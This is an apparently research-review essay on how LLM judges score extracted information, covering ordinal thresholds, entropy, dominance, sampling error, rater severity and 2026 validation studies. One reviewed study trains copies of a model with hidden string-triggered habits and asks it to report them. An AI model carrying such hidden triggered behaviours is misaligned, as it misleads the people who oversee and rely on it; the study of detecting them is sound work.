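### Why a scale is most informative near its thresholds

A judge with no noise would give a 2 to every candidate whose closeness falls between the upper two thresholds. Candidates at 0.1 and 0.9 would get the same score, while candidates at 0.9 and 1.1 would get different scores despite being much closer together. In the gavage example, "Rats received 10 mg/kg by mouth every day" and "Rats received 10 mg/kg by oral gavage once a day" could both get a 2, although the second is more exact about the route.

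A noise-free judge gives both candidates a 2 every time. With a noisy judge, repeated scores can separate them, because the better candidate crosses the upper threshold more often. At a discrimination of 2, the long-run averages are 1.65 for the candidate at 0.1 and 2.30 for the one at 0.9. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Format is the Filter* that repeated sampling, or weighting the levels by the probabilities the judge assigns to them, would make a coarse scale effectively continuous.

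Statisticians measure how well a score pins down θ with Fisher information:

I(θ) = sum over the levels of (slope of P(score = k))² ÷ P(score = k)

Here the slope is the rate at which the probability of a level changes with θ. Information is high where a small change in closeness greatly changes the likely score. The next table gives this information for the same two judges.

| Closeness of the candidate | Noisy judge (a = 2) | Sharp judge (a = 6) |
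|---|---|---|
| −1.5, on the threshold between 0 and 1 | 1.04 | 9.00 |
| −0.75, in the middle of level 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 0, on the threshold between 1 and 2 | 1.13 | 9.02 |
| 0.5, in the middle of level 2 | 1.15 | 3.10 |
| 1, on the threshold between 2 and 3 | 1.09 | 9.02 |
| 2, well inside level 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The sharp judge is excellent at deciding which side of a threshold a candidate falls on, but its scores give little information about where the candidate lies within a level. In the middle of level 1, they are even slightly less informative than the noisy judge's scores. Both judges also give little information about differences deep inside level 3, which makes it hard to compare two good extraction models whose output is mostly in that range.

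Information from independent scores adds up, and the standard deviation of the resulting estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026) uses this relation for questions about Parkinson's disease. Even with ten independent scores from the noisy judge, the estimate for the candidate at 0.5 would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is more than a quarter of the width of level 2.

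Samejima proved that splitting a level in two never reduces the information, although the gain may be small. One of the reasoning problems had four levels, but its lowest and highest thresholds were only 0.34 apart. Grading it added less information than grading a three-level problem with thresholds 0.81 apart. The same proof implies that reducing graded scores to yes or no never adds information. With a cut at level 2, the noisy judge's information about a candidate at closeness 1 drops from 1.09 to 0.42.

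The proof assumes that the other thresholds and the discrimination are fixed, which may not hold for an LLM judge. A judge choosing among more levels may apply all of them less consistently, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The ceiling of two bits

A simpler limit comes from counting the levels. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Four equally common levels carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits per score, and no other mix of four levels carries as much. The general formula is the entropy

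H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

where p₀ to p₃ are the shares of scores at each level. Raising 2 to the power H converts the result into an effective number of equally used levels.

| Shares at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Entropy in bits | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 5%, 5%, 10%, 80% | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 2%, 3%, 5%, 90% | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.00 | 1.0 |

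When 80% of extractions get a 3, the four-level scale carries about as much information as a balanced yes-or-no verdict. The base oracle's scores in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* were uneven in a different way, with almost none at level 2. The entropy of all its scores was between 1.03 and 1.38 bits, depending on how those below 2 were divided between 1 and 0.

This effect also occurs with longer scales. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. A five-level scale was equivalent to 3.3 to 4.4 equally used levels, and a scale from 0 to 100 to only 7 to 12, because most of the judges' scores were multiples of five.

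The entropy of a score is an upper limit on the information it carries about the candidate, because entropy also includes noise. A judge that picks among the four levels uniformly at random produces scores with 2 bits of entropy and no information about the candidate. In the earlier example, the noisy judge's score for the candidate at 0.5 has 1.63 bits of entropy, all of it noise because the candidate's closeness is fixed. If every candidate's score were that noisy, a score could carry at most 2 − 1.63 = 0.37 bits about closeness. The sharp judge's score for the same candidate has 0.55 bits of noise.

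Low entropy can also make a poor judge look reliable. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether rewording a prompt changes the judge's verdict, reports entropy because a judge that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent but has an entropy of zero. None of the 25 judges tested did this. When they rated coherence on a five-level scale, 13 used all five levels and 12 used four.

### An average depends on what each level is worth

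The assumption of equal steps behind an average score can decide which system ranks first. Consider two made-up systems:

| System | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 1.9 |
| B | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.9 |

Both systems would score 63.3% under the normalisation in *LabOPBench*. But A gets half of its extractions right and returns something unrelated for 30% of them, while B is nearly always partly right but seldom exact.

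The anchors allow other values too. With 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, B leads:

A: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.650

B: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.675

If scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, A leads by 0.60 to 0.47. If a score of 1 is worth u and a score of 2 is worth v, A leads whenever 2u + 5v is less than 4. Equal steps, with u = 1/3 and v = 2/3, give exactly 4, so the averages tie.

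The statistics blog post *Ordinal data* (2025) describes the same problem with medical outcomes. A death is worse than a heart attack, but an ordinal scale doesn't show whether one death is worse than five heart attacks. In extraction, the trade-off depends on what happens to partly right values. If a person has to look up every value that isn't exact, a 2 saves little work and A is the better system. If the values are only search terms for finding relevant studies, a 2 may be nearly as good as a 3, and B is better.

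Schröder and Yitzhaki (2020), in *Exploring the Robustness of Country Rankings by Educational Attainment*, treated mathematics scores from the 2012 PISA tests, an international comparison of school students, as ordinal. They found that rescaling the scores could change country rankings based on averages, even when the scores stayed in the same order.

Some evidence suggests that treating levels as numbers often does little harm. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), on research into wellbeing, recounts that a 2004 study got very similar results from ordinary regression and from models for ordered answers. Another study found that people's reports had a nearly linear relationship with the underlying quantity. However, that evidence comes from people rating their own lives, and the steps on a match scale depend on the wording of its anchors.

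Agreeing on a range for each level is often enough. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) proposes a method for checking whether a result keeps its sign over a range of plausible transformations. Suppose a team decides that a 1 is worth at most 0.4 and a 2 at most 0.6. Then 2u + 5v can't exceed 3.8, so A leads for any values within those limits.

### When no choice of values can reverse a ranking

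Some rankings hold for every set of values that respects the order of the levels. If the levels are worth v₀ ≤ v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ v₃, the average value of a system's scores is

v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × P(score ≥ 1) + (v₂ − v₁) × P(score ≥ 2) + (v₃ − v₂) × P(score ≥ 3)

None of the differences in brackets is negative. So if one system's share of scores at or above every level is at least as large as its rival's, its average can't be lower, whatever values the levels are given. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. If each system has the larger share at or above some level, either can have the higher average, depending on the values.

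The next table applies the condition to A, B and a third system, C, whose scores are 0 (10%), 1 (10%), 2 (30%) and 3 (50%).

| System | Level 1 or above | Level 2 or above | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 50% | 1.9 |
| B | 100% | 80% | 10% | 1.9 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 50% | 2.2 |

C dominates A, so it ranks higher under any values that keep the four levels in order. C's average is 0.3 higher than B's, but C doesn't dominate B because B never returns anything unrelated. If the levels are worth 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, B averages 0.945 and C averages 0.875. Someone who mainly wants to avoid unrelated output might choose those values, though few users would.

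In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend testing for dominance before comparing averages. In one of their invented examples, college students report being sad more often than Marines on average, but 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students are always sad. Saying that students are sadder would therefore misdescribe both groups.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating levels as ordinary numbers can produce false alarms, miss differences and even reverse the order of two averages relative to the underlying closeness. Averaging several ratings did not solve the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models, which are threshold models with normally distributed noise. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, cite this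 work for the claim that leaderboards which average ordinal scores produce "systematic inversions". Liddell and Kruschke showed that inversions can happen, but not that any particular leaderboard contains them.

Such an inversion can arise even when the judge makes no errors. In a constructed example with the same thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1, two systems have normally distributed closeness. The steady system has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the erratic one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The erratic system has the higher average closeness but the lower average score, 2.31 against 2.65. Its best extractions can't score more than 3, however far they are above the top threshold, while its bad ones drop to 1 or 0.

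The average score isn't clearly the wrong guide for extraction here. The steady system has the larger share of scores at or above every level, so it dominates the erratic one. The erratic system's only advantage is in closeness above the top threshold, where the judge gives everything a 3 and a user may not care about the difference. An ordered-probit model infers that part of the distribution by assuming the distribution is normal. Samejima warned that the unit and origin of such an underlying scale are arbitrary, so equal distances at different points on it need not mean the same thing. Dominance between two sets of scores doesn't depend on normality or on equal distances having the same meaning.

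### Sampling error

The percentages so far leave out chance. An average over 100 candidates would be somewhat different with another 100. If the scores of two systems have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and come from independent samples of n₁ and n₂ candidates, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

With a standard deviation of 0.9 and 100 candidates per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems' average scores is 0.127. At the usual 95% level, the averages must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 0.25, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This difference is equivalent to more than eight points on a scale from 0 to 100.

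This test would detect a true difference of 0.25 only about half the time. With samples of this size, the true difference must be about 0.36 for an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same probability takes about 1,270 candidates per system.

Scoring both systems on the same documents makes them easier to compare, because hard documents lower both averages. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference needed to tell the systems apart with 100 documents falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Scoring many fields from each document helps less than scoring the same number of fields from separate documents, because in a project like Bayer's, one badly scanned report could spoil dozens of values at once.

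### Judges with different severity

If a judge is consistently too strict, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average, as Katoch and colleagues point out. This matters most when different judges have scored the systems being compared.

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, includes a term for severity. For extraction it can take the form

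ln(P(score = k) ÷ P(score = k − 1)) = θ − δ − s − τ_k

where θ is now the ability of the extraction system, δ the difficulty of the field, s the severity of the judge and τ_k the threshold between levels k − 1 and k. A stricter judge has a larger s, which lowers the odds of the higher level at every step.

The next table compares how a neutral judge and a judge with a severity of 1 would score a system with an ability of 0.5 on a field of difficulty 0, with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.

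| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (s = 0) | 3.6% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 1.93 |
| Severe (s = 1) | 17.4% | 47.4% | 28.7% | 6.4% | 1.24 |

The system is the same in both rows, but its average falls by 0.69, nearly three times the smallest difference that could be distinguished from sampling error with 100 candidates per system. The share at level 2 or above halves, from 70% to 35%. If one judge scores both systems, this shift affects both and distorts their ranking much less.

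The model can separate a judge's severity from a system's ability only if the judges score some of the same candidates. If the neutral judge scores only system A and the severe judge scores only system B, a low average for B could be due to a strict judge or a weak system. Overlapping scores show how strict the judges are relative to each other, but comparing them with people also requires human scores.

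The thresholds in this formula differ from Samejima's because the formula compares neighbouring levels. τ₂ is the point at which a 1 and a 2 are equally likely for an average field and a neutral judge, whereas Samejima's b₂ is the point at which a candidate has an even chance of scoring at least 2. Masters (1982) explains the difference in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* and extends the approach to tests whose items differ in the number and structure of their levels.

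Samejima's thresholds rise by definition, but the Rasch thresholds can come out in the wrong order. If τ₂ is 1 and τ₃ is 0, a system is more likely to score 2 than 1 only if its ability is above 1, and more likely to score 2 than 3 only if its ability is below 0. No system meets both conditions, so 2 is never the most likely score, and the scale works more like one with three levels.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found such disordered thresholds when nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five levels were in no consistent order. Yet Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.758 on the violence question. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that every level of their scale is useful. Merging neighbouring levels may be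 the simplest remedy.

Judges also differ in more than severity. The standard many-facet model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. The graded response model can give each judge its own discrimination and thresholds, and software such as *AGORA* (2026) builds on this model to combine several judges' scores.

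## Studies that check judges against human ratings of extracted information

Thresholds, noise and severity all affect a judge's scores, but a formula can't show how large these effects are for a particular judge and rubric. To find out, researchers have people score some of the same candidates. A typical validation study has three steps:

1. The researchers draw a sample of the candidates that the judge has scored.
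2. At least two people score the sample with the judge's rubric, without seeing its scores or each other's.
3. The researchers compare the judge with the people, and the people with one another, on the same items and with the same statistic.

Agreement between human raters is the benchmark for a judge's agreement with them, but a judge can exceed it by matching the majority rating of several people more closely than those people match one another.

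Four studies from 2026 follow this design at least in part. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used a judge to compare rewritten entry rules for clinical trials with the rules the trials adopted. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026), the judge assessed facts taken from research papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge sorted errors in literature references. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own hidden habits with the habits researchers had trained into them.

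| Study | What the judge assigns | Human-rated sample | Kappa between raters | Kappa between judge and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and Abbasi-Asl | A score from 0 to 4 | 200 ratings of 160 texts | 0.531 to 0.823 (weighted) | 0.694 (weighted) |
| Tan and colleagues | One of four verdicts | 100 pairs | 0.906 | 0.80 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | One of three error labels | 521 fields | Only one annotator | 0.67 |
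| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Yes or no | 173 descriptions | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.41 to 0.61 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because their scales, statistics and mix of items differ. The last two columns also don't always cover the same items or the same kind of rater. Still, the table shows that a judge can fall within the human range on one task and clearly below it on another.

### RECITE's graded score and its yes-or-no verdict

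A clinical trial's eligibility criteria are the rules on who may take part. Sponsors often change them after registering a trial and describe the change in an amended protocol. Ro and Abbasi-Asl collected 11,913 such changes from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and tested 15 language models on a sample of 3,116. Each model received the original criteria and the protocol document, and had to find the instructions for the change and write the new criteria.

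GPT-4o then compared each result with the criteria the trial adopted and scored the match from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the two texts are essentially identical, a 3 that they correspond well with minor differences, a 2 that notable gaps remain, a 1 that there are major omissions, and a 0 that the texts don't correspond. GPT-4o also gave a separate verdict of correct or incorrect.

Ten domain experts rated 160 of these texts, giving 200 pairs of human and judge ratings. On the graded scale, the quadratic-weighted kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.694 ± 0.096, within the range of agreement among the experts. On the yes-or-no verdict, kappa was only 0.292 ± 0.286. Ro and Abbasi-Asl attribute the difference to the verdict, which "discards information about partial agreement", and made the graded score their main measure.

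That explanation covers only part of the gap. If two raters' scores have the same distribution, weighted kappa on a graded scale and plain kappa on a yes-or-no scale both equal the ordinary correlation. Suppose the judge's and the experts' impressions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.694. Reducing both to yes or no at the median gives a kappa of 0.49, and a stricter cutoff that only a quarter of the texts pass gives 0.46. The loss of information could therefore lower kappa to just under 0.5, but something else would have to explain the rest of the drop to 0.292.

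One possible explanation is that the judge and the experts used different cutoffs. The results for six of the 15 models show the judge's cutoff. The averages are the paper's normalised scores multiplied by four.

| Model | Average out of 4 | Level 3 or above | Level 4 | Verdict "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.02 | 77.0% | 27.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 75.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.97 | 70.1% | 30.7% | 25% |
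| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.76 | 61.6% | 37.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.69 | 66.5% | 5.8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.57 | 60.8% | 34.6% | 35% |

For all 14 models with both figures, the share of "correct" verdicts is within six percentage points of the share at level 4. For GPT-4.1, that share of "correct" verdicts is more than 60 points below the share at level 3 or above. The judge evidently marked texts "correct" only if they were nearly identical to the target. But an expert asked whether revised criteria are acceptable might well say yes to a text with minor differences.

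A constructed example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge and an expert agree on the grade of every text, with 25% of texts at level 4, 50% at level 3 and 25% lower. Their weighted kappa is 1. If the judge says yes only to level 4 and the expert says yes to levels 3 and 4, they agree on half of the verdicts, while chance agreement is 37.5%. Kappa for these verdicts is only (0.5 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.20.

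Applying the same cutoff to both sets of graded scores and recalculating kappa would distinguish between the two explanations. If kappa rose to nearly 0.5, different cutoffs would be the main cause of the low figure. If it stayed near 0.3, that would mean the judge and the experts really disagree about which texts are good enough.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl also point out that the binary kappa has about three times the standard deviation of the weighted one. Sampling error could explain most of that. The standard error of a plain kappa is roughly

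√(p_o × (1 − p_o) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of rated items and p_o and p_e are the observed and chance agreement. Suppose each expert supplied 20 of the 200 ratings, and the judge and the experts each accepted 20% of the texts. Then p_e is 0.68, a kappa of 0.292 implies a p_o of 0.773, and the standard error is 0.29. For a correlation of 0.694 measured on 20 items, the standard error is about 0.12. The reported spreads of 0.286 and 0.096 are close to these values, so they may show little more than that each expert rated few texts.

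The graded result also has a weakness, because the range of 0.531 to 0.823 between experts is based on little overlap. If each of the 160 texts had at least one expert rating, then at most 40 of the 200 ratings can have been second ratings of a text. The range is also wide enough to include both a fairly poor judge and a very good one. According to the paper itself, nobody has measured the judge's reliability against experts at scale.

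### One set of scores, several rankings

The ranking of models in the same results depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4o beats Llama 3.1 70B on the average, by 2.98 to 2.76, and on the share of texts at level 3 or above. But Llama produces a level 4 text 37.2% of the time and GPT-4o only 25.0%. When all 15 models are ranked by the share at level 4 instead of the average, Llama rises from seventh to first, Qwen3-32B rises from tenth to second, and GPT-4o falls from second to sixth.

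Llama's scores are more extreme than GPT-4o's in both directions. About 38% of Llama's texts score below 3, compared with 25% for GPT-4o, and those weaker texts average 1.4 for Llama and 1.9 for GPT-4o. Neither model has the larger share of texts at or above every level, so their ranking depends on how much a 3 counts relative to the other scores. By contrast, two thirds of GPT-4.1's texts reach level 3 or above, but only about one in 17 reaches level 4.

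For someone revising a trial protocol, a text scored 3 may be much less than three quarters as useful as one scored 4. The minor differences allowed at level 3 could include a minimum kidney function of 60 ml per minute where the new rule sets 30, which changes who can join the trial. If staff have to check every text below level 4 line by line, Llama saves them more work than GPT-4o does.

However, the human ratings give little support to the judge's line between 3 and 4. This distinction matters most to a user who wants finished text, but it has the least evidence behind it. Quadratic weights penalise disagreements between neighbouring levels only lightly, so a judge could reach 0.694 while often confusing a 3 with a 4. The yes-or-no verdict is the closest test of this boundary, because the judge answered yes for about as many texts as it put at level 4. Its agreement with the experts on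 that verdict was poor.

The paper's abstract names Gemma 2 9B as the best open-weight model, with a normalised score of 0.742, but the results table lists Qwen2.5-72B at 0.754, which is also higher than GPT-4o's 0.745. The ranking needs care because these three averages are nearly the same, while individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

### Most disagreements involve partial credit

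Rao and Callison-Burch publish enough detail to show which levels people and judges confuse, which an overall kappa doesn't. They asked three language models with web search to write a reference for each of 931 papers in BibTeX, a format that puts the author, title, year and so on in separate fields. A program compared the fields with publishers' records and settled 93.6% of them by fixed rules. The remaining 1,472 fields went to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

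For each field, the judge answered two yes-or-no questions. If the value overlapped meaningfully with the correct one, the label was "partial". For example, "Vaswani, A. et al." is partial when the correct value is a full list of eight authors. If the value didn't overlap but clearly came from a different paper, the label was "substituted". Otherwise, it was "fabricated". A human annotator used the same procedure to label 521 fields from this pool and from later runs in which the models could also look up references in a database.

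| | Annotator: partial | Annotator: substituted | Annotator: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: partial | 252 | 12 | 1 | 265 |
| Judge: substituted | 16 | 69 | 13 | 98 |
| Judge: fabricated | 44 | 16 | 98 | 158 |
| Total | 312 | 97 | 112 | 521 |

The judge and the annotator agreed on 419 fields, or 80.4%. Of the 102 disagreements, 73 were about whether a value deserved partial credit, and in 60 of those the annotator gave it and the judge didn't. When the judge gave partial credit, the annotator agreed 95% of the time, but the judge withheld partial credit from about one in five of the fields that the annotator thought deserved it.

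More than a third of the disagreements come from one gap in the rubric. BibTeX has a field for the type of publication, such as "article" for a journal paper or "misc" for anything else. When a model wrote "misc" for a journal article, the judge labeled the value fabricated because the two words have nothing in common, while the annotator labeled it partial because the types are related. This happened in 37 of the 39 sampled fields of that kind. The judge's instructions give examples of partial matches for authors, venues, titles, pages, years and identifiers, but none for publication types. Adding a sentence on these might have removed most of the 37 disagreements without switching to a different judge.

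Rao and Callison-Burch attribute all 29 disagreements about DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, to a second pattern. A preprint and its published version have different DOIs, and the judge tended to label the preprint's DOI "substituted", as if it belonged to another paper, while the annotator labelled it "partial". But the table has only 16 cases with this pair of labels across all fields, so at least 13 of the 29 disagreements must have another cause.

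Excluding publication types raises kappa from 0.67 to 0.77, and excluding DOIs as well raises it to 0.84. The researchers chose these exclusions, which remove 22% of the sample, after seeing the disagreements. The 0.84 describes how well the judge handles the easier fields, and a user who needs DOIs can't leave them out.

Even for the seven easier fields, the pooled kappa of 0.84 overstates agreement in most cases. Only the year has a higher kappa on its own, while authors have 0.80, pages 0.67, titles 0.54 and venues 0.43. The pooled kappa can exceed nearly all the individual ones because the fields have different mixes of labels. Wrong titles are usually partly right, whereas wrong page numbers are often invented. A judge that relied only on these patterns, and couldn't tell one title from another, would still agree with people more often than chance across the pooled sample. Anyone who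 extracts several kinds of field should therefore calculate agreement for each.

None of the three labels means a full match, because the program had already set aside the correct fields. The study therefore covers only the lower part of a match scale, where a judge decides whether a flawed candidate deserves any credit. It can't show whether the judge would separate a 2 from a 3 as a person would.

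### When people agree better than the judge

Having two people annotate the same items can show whether disagreement comes from the task or from the judge. Tan and colleagues extracted details such as study populations, sample sizes and statistical results from 52 papers in five fields. Their judge compares each extraction with an expert's annotation and labels it exact, over-detailed, less detailed or no match. For example, "children aged 5–18 years" is over-detailed if the expert wrote "children", and "children" is less detailed if the expert wrote "children aged 5–18 years".

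The researchers drew 100 pairs, balanced across the four verdicts. Two annotators with graduate training in computational linguistics labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The annotators agreed on 93 pairs, with a kappa of 0.906. The judge agreed with them 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, but these figures cover only those 93 pairs.

Leaving out the disputed pairs makes the judge look better than it would if it were compared with the annotators on all 100 pairs. It matched the annotators on about 79 of the 93 undisputed pairs, and it can have matched at most one of them on each of the seven disputed pairs. Its average agreement with an annotator over all 100 pairs was therefore no higher than 82.5%, compared with 93% between the annotators. People applied the rubric consistently, so ambiguity in the task can't explain most of the judge's errors.

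The effect of those errors on the results depends on which verdicts a score counts as correct. The strict score counts only exact matches, the medium score also counts over-detailed ones, and the lenient score also counts less detailed ones. Confusing "exact" with "over-detailed" changes only the strict score, but confusing "over-detailed" with "less detailed" changes the medium score, the paper's main measure. A single kappa for all four verdicts doesn't show which confusion is more common.

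Under the medium score, an extraction can also count as correct when it includes details that nobody has checked against the paper. The judge compares the extraction with the annotation, so if the study covered children aged 3 to 12, "children aged 5–18 years" could still count as over-detailed and therefore correct. The human annotators saw the same two texts and would probably make the same mistake, so high agreement between them and the judge wouldn't reveal it.

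Kutsyk and Zieliński found a larger gap between the judge and the raters. They compared two methods of making copies of the model Qwen3-14B describe hidden habits they had acquired, such as answering in French when a certain string appears in the prompt. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each description matched the actual habit. Under its instructions, "I have issues with response length" matches a tendency to give very long answers, but "I sometimes communicate poorly" doesn't.

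The paper's first author, three volunteers and two language models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol) checked the judge. The author and the two models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.66. Each agreed less with the judge, at 0.61 for the author, 0.56 for Opus and 0.41 for Sol. The researchers conclude that the judge makes systematic errors, beyond the noise expected in a difficult task. That is plausible, but two of these three raters are language models, so the comparison doesn't show how closely people agree with one another. The volunteers' majority rating agreed with the judge at only 0.31, about half the author's figure, so the judge's measured agreement with people depends on which people do the rating.

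Overall, the judge gave positive verdicts about 25% more often than the majority of the human raters, and only 64% of its positive verdicts in the sample were right by their standard. The errors were concentrated in a few habits. When raters voted on the judge's positive verdicts, 25 of 28 votes confirmed them for the habit of answering in French, but only 3 of 29 did for the habit of phrasing everything as a request for cooperation. A single kappa for the whole study doesn't show this difference, and a comparison between systems could mislead if one of them mostly has the habits that the judge overrates.

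A second judge used a 0-to-3 scale to score descriptions that failed the yes-or-no test. A 3 means the description matches the target behaviour despite failing that test, and a 2 means it captures a recognisable part of it. A 1 is a specific but unrelated claim, and a 0 is something any chatbot might say about itself, such as that it can make mistakes. For someone investigating a model, a 1 is worse than a 0 because a confident false claim sends them after the wrong behaviour, while a generic one only wastes a little time. Averaging the scores would therefore give models more credit for inventing habits than for making generic statements. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoid this by treating the levels as separate categories and reporting the share of invented claims.

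Raters sorted 97 descriptions into invented claims, related claims and neither, and the researchers compared only "invented" with everything else, so they didn't validate each of the four levels separately. The kappa between the judge and the majority of all raters was 0.38. When the judge called a claim invented, raters agreed at least 80% of the time, but the judge caught only 51% to 56% of the claims they considered invented. The prompt may be partly responsible, since the judge has to give a 2 rather than a 1 if any element of a claim is significantly similar to the examples of the target behaviour.

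These misses affected the two methods differently. The judge marked 59% of the older method's descriptions and 29% of the new method's as invented, a ratio of about 2. A correction based on all six raters' votes changed the rates to 59% and 35%, a ratio of 1.7. A correction based on the volunteers' votes alone gave a ratio of 1.3. The new method had the lower rate in each case, so the judge could show which method invents less, but not by how much.

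### When experts disagree about the reference

Reference answers are less reliable when the experts who supply them disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven experts and four language models answered a long questionnaire about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. Three of the experts assessed each paper. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha on multiple-choice questions was only 0.34. The researchers considered this misleading because at least two of the three experts chose the same answer in 310 of 336 cases (92%), so they replaced alpha with their own measures.

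Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. But agreement between two out of three people is an easy standard to meet. If three people choose at random among three options, at least two of them will match 78% of the time, and with two options they always will. The better evidence for the experts' reliability is that all three chose the same answer in most cases. Their majority answer is still much less secure on questions where they often split, such as whether a sample was large enough.

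The experts differed more on free-text questions, often without contradicting each other. When asked about a study's limitations, one might mention the sample size and another the quality of the tissue samples. If either answer became the reference, a judge scoring the other for overlap would give it a low score, even though both are correct. GPT-5, the judge in this study, scored the overlap between pairs of answers from 0 to 4 and found little overlap between experts on two questions about methods. A low match score on a free-text question may only mean that the reference left out a valid point.

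The researchers therefore combined the three experts' answers into one reference for each of 75 cases, and the judge scored each model's answer against it on a second scale from 0 to 4. Most answers scored 2 or more. A combined reference is fairer to an answer that includes a valid point only one expert thought of, but it sets a standard that no single expert met. It also favors the language models, because they wrote longer answers that covered more points.

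The four models' scores for overlap with the reference did not differ significantly (p = 0.09), although a manual check found differences in accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements in the 75 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash made two and GPT-5 Nano made seven. For example, GPT-5 Nano wrongly said that a study lacked appropriate controls and called this a critical flaw. Seven false statements in 75 answers might be too few to change an average much, but the score was also designed to measure how much of the reference an answer covers, not whether anything it adds is true.

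GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The researchers regarded bias towards its own answers as negligible because it scored overlap rather than choosing a winner, and because it wasn't told which model had written each answer. These precautions don't rule out the bias, since GPT-5 may still match answers more readily when their wording resembles its own. Comparing its scores with human ratings of the same pairs, separately for each model that wrote the answers, can test for this directly. The researchers did validate the judge's scoring on a subset of answers from each model.

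### Easy items, small samples and rare errors

A sample with many easy items makes a judge look better. In a hypothetical example, a judge and a person give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 difficult extractions. Each says yes to half, and they agree on 70, so kappa is 0.40. If we add 100 plainly correct extractions that both accept, agreement rises to 85% and kappa to 0.60, although the judge is no better at the difficult cases.

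*RECITE* probably has many such items. Ro and Abbasi-Asl note that many eligibility criteria changed only trivially. In 57% of the sample, the old and new texts were more than 95% similar, so a model that copied the old criteria would be nearly right. GPT-4o reached level 3 or above in 75.3% of all cases, but in only 68.4% of those with larger changes. The reported kappa combines easy and difficult texts, and the judge may well agree less with experts on the larger changes.

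Easy items can also change a ranking. Gemma 2 9B's short context window held only 23.5% of the protocol text on average, while GPT-4o's held 99.4%. Gemma still reached level 4 more often, in 30.7% of cases compared with 25.0%. In the cases with larger changes, the two were almost equal, at 18.8% and 19.0%. The published shares imply rates of about 40% for Gemma and 30% for GPT-4o in the remaining cases. Gemma's advantage therefore came from texts that needed hardly any revision, where the protocol mattered least.

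However, text similarity is an imperfect guide to difficulty. The criteria are about 3,300 characters long on average, so changing a limit from 60 to 30 leaves more than 99% of the text unchanged. Such a change counts as easy even if it is the whole purpose of the amendment.

Most of the human-rated samples are also too small to show reliably that a judge with a kappa of 0.80 is better than one with 0.75, though they can show that a judge is much better than chance. The formula for the standard error of kappa gives a 95% range of about 0.61 to 0.73 for the result from Rao and Callison-Burch, and about 0.70 to 0.90 for the result from Tan and colleagues, who had fewer than 100 usable pairs.

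Serious but rare errors are harder still to test. If 2% of a model's extractions contain a wrong number, a random sample of 100 will include two of them on average, and 13% of such samples will include none. Choosing equal numbers of candidates from each score level, as several of these studies did with their judges' verdicts, doesn't help if the judge gives the wrong numbers a 3, because they are then mixed in with many correct extractions. Researchers can instead change a digit in some correct extractions and add these to the sample, so that it contains enough errors to compare the judge's scores with the raters'.

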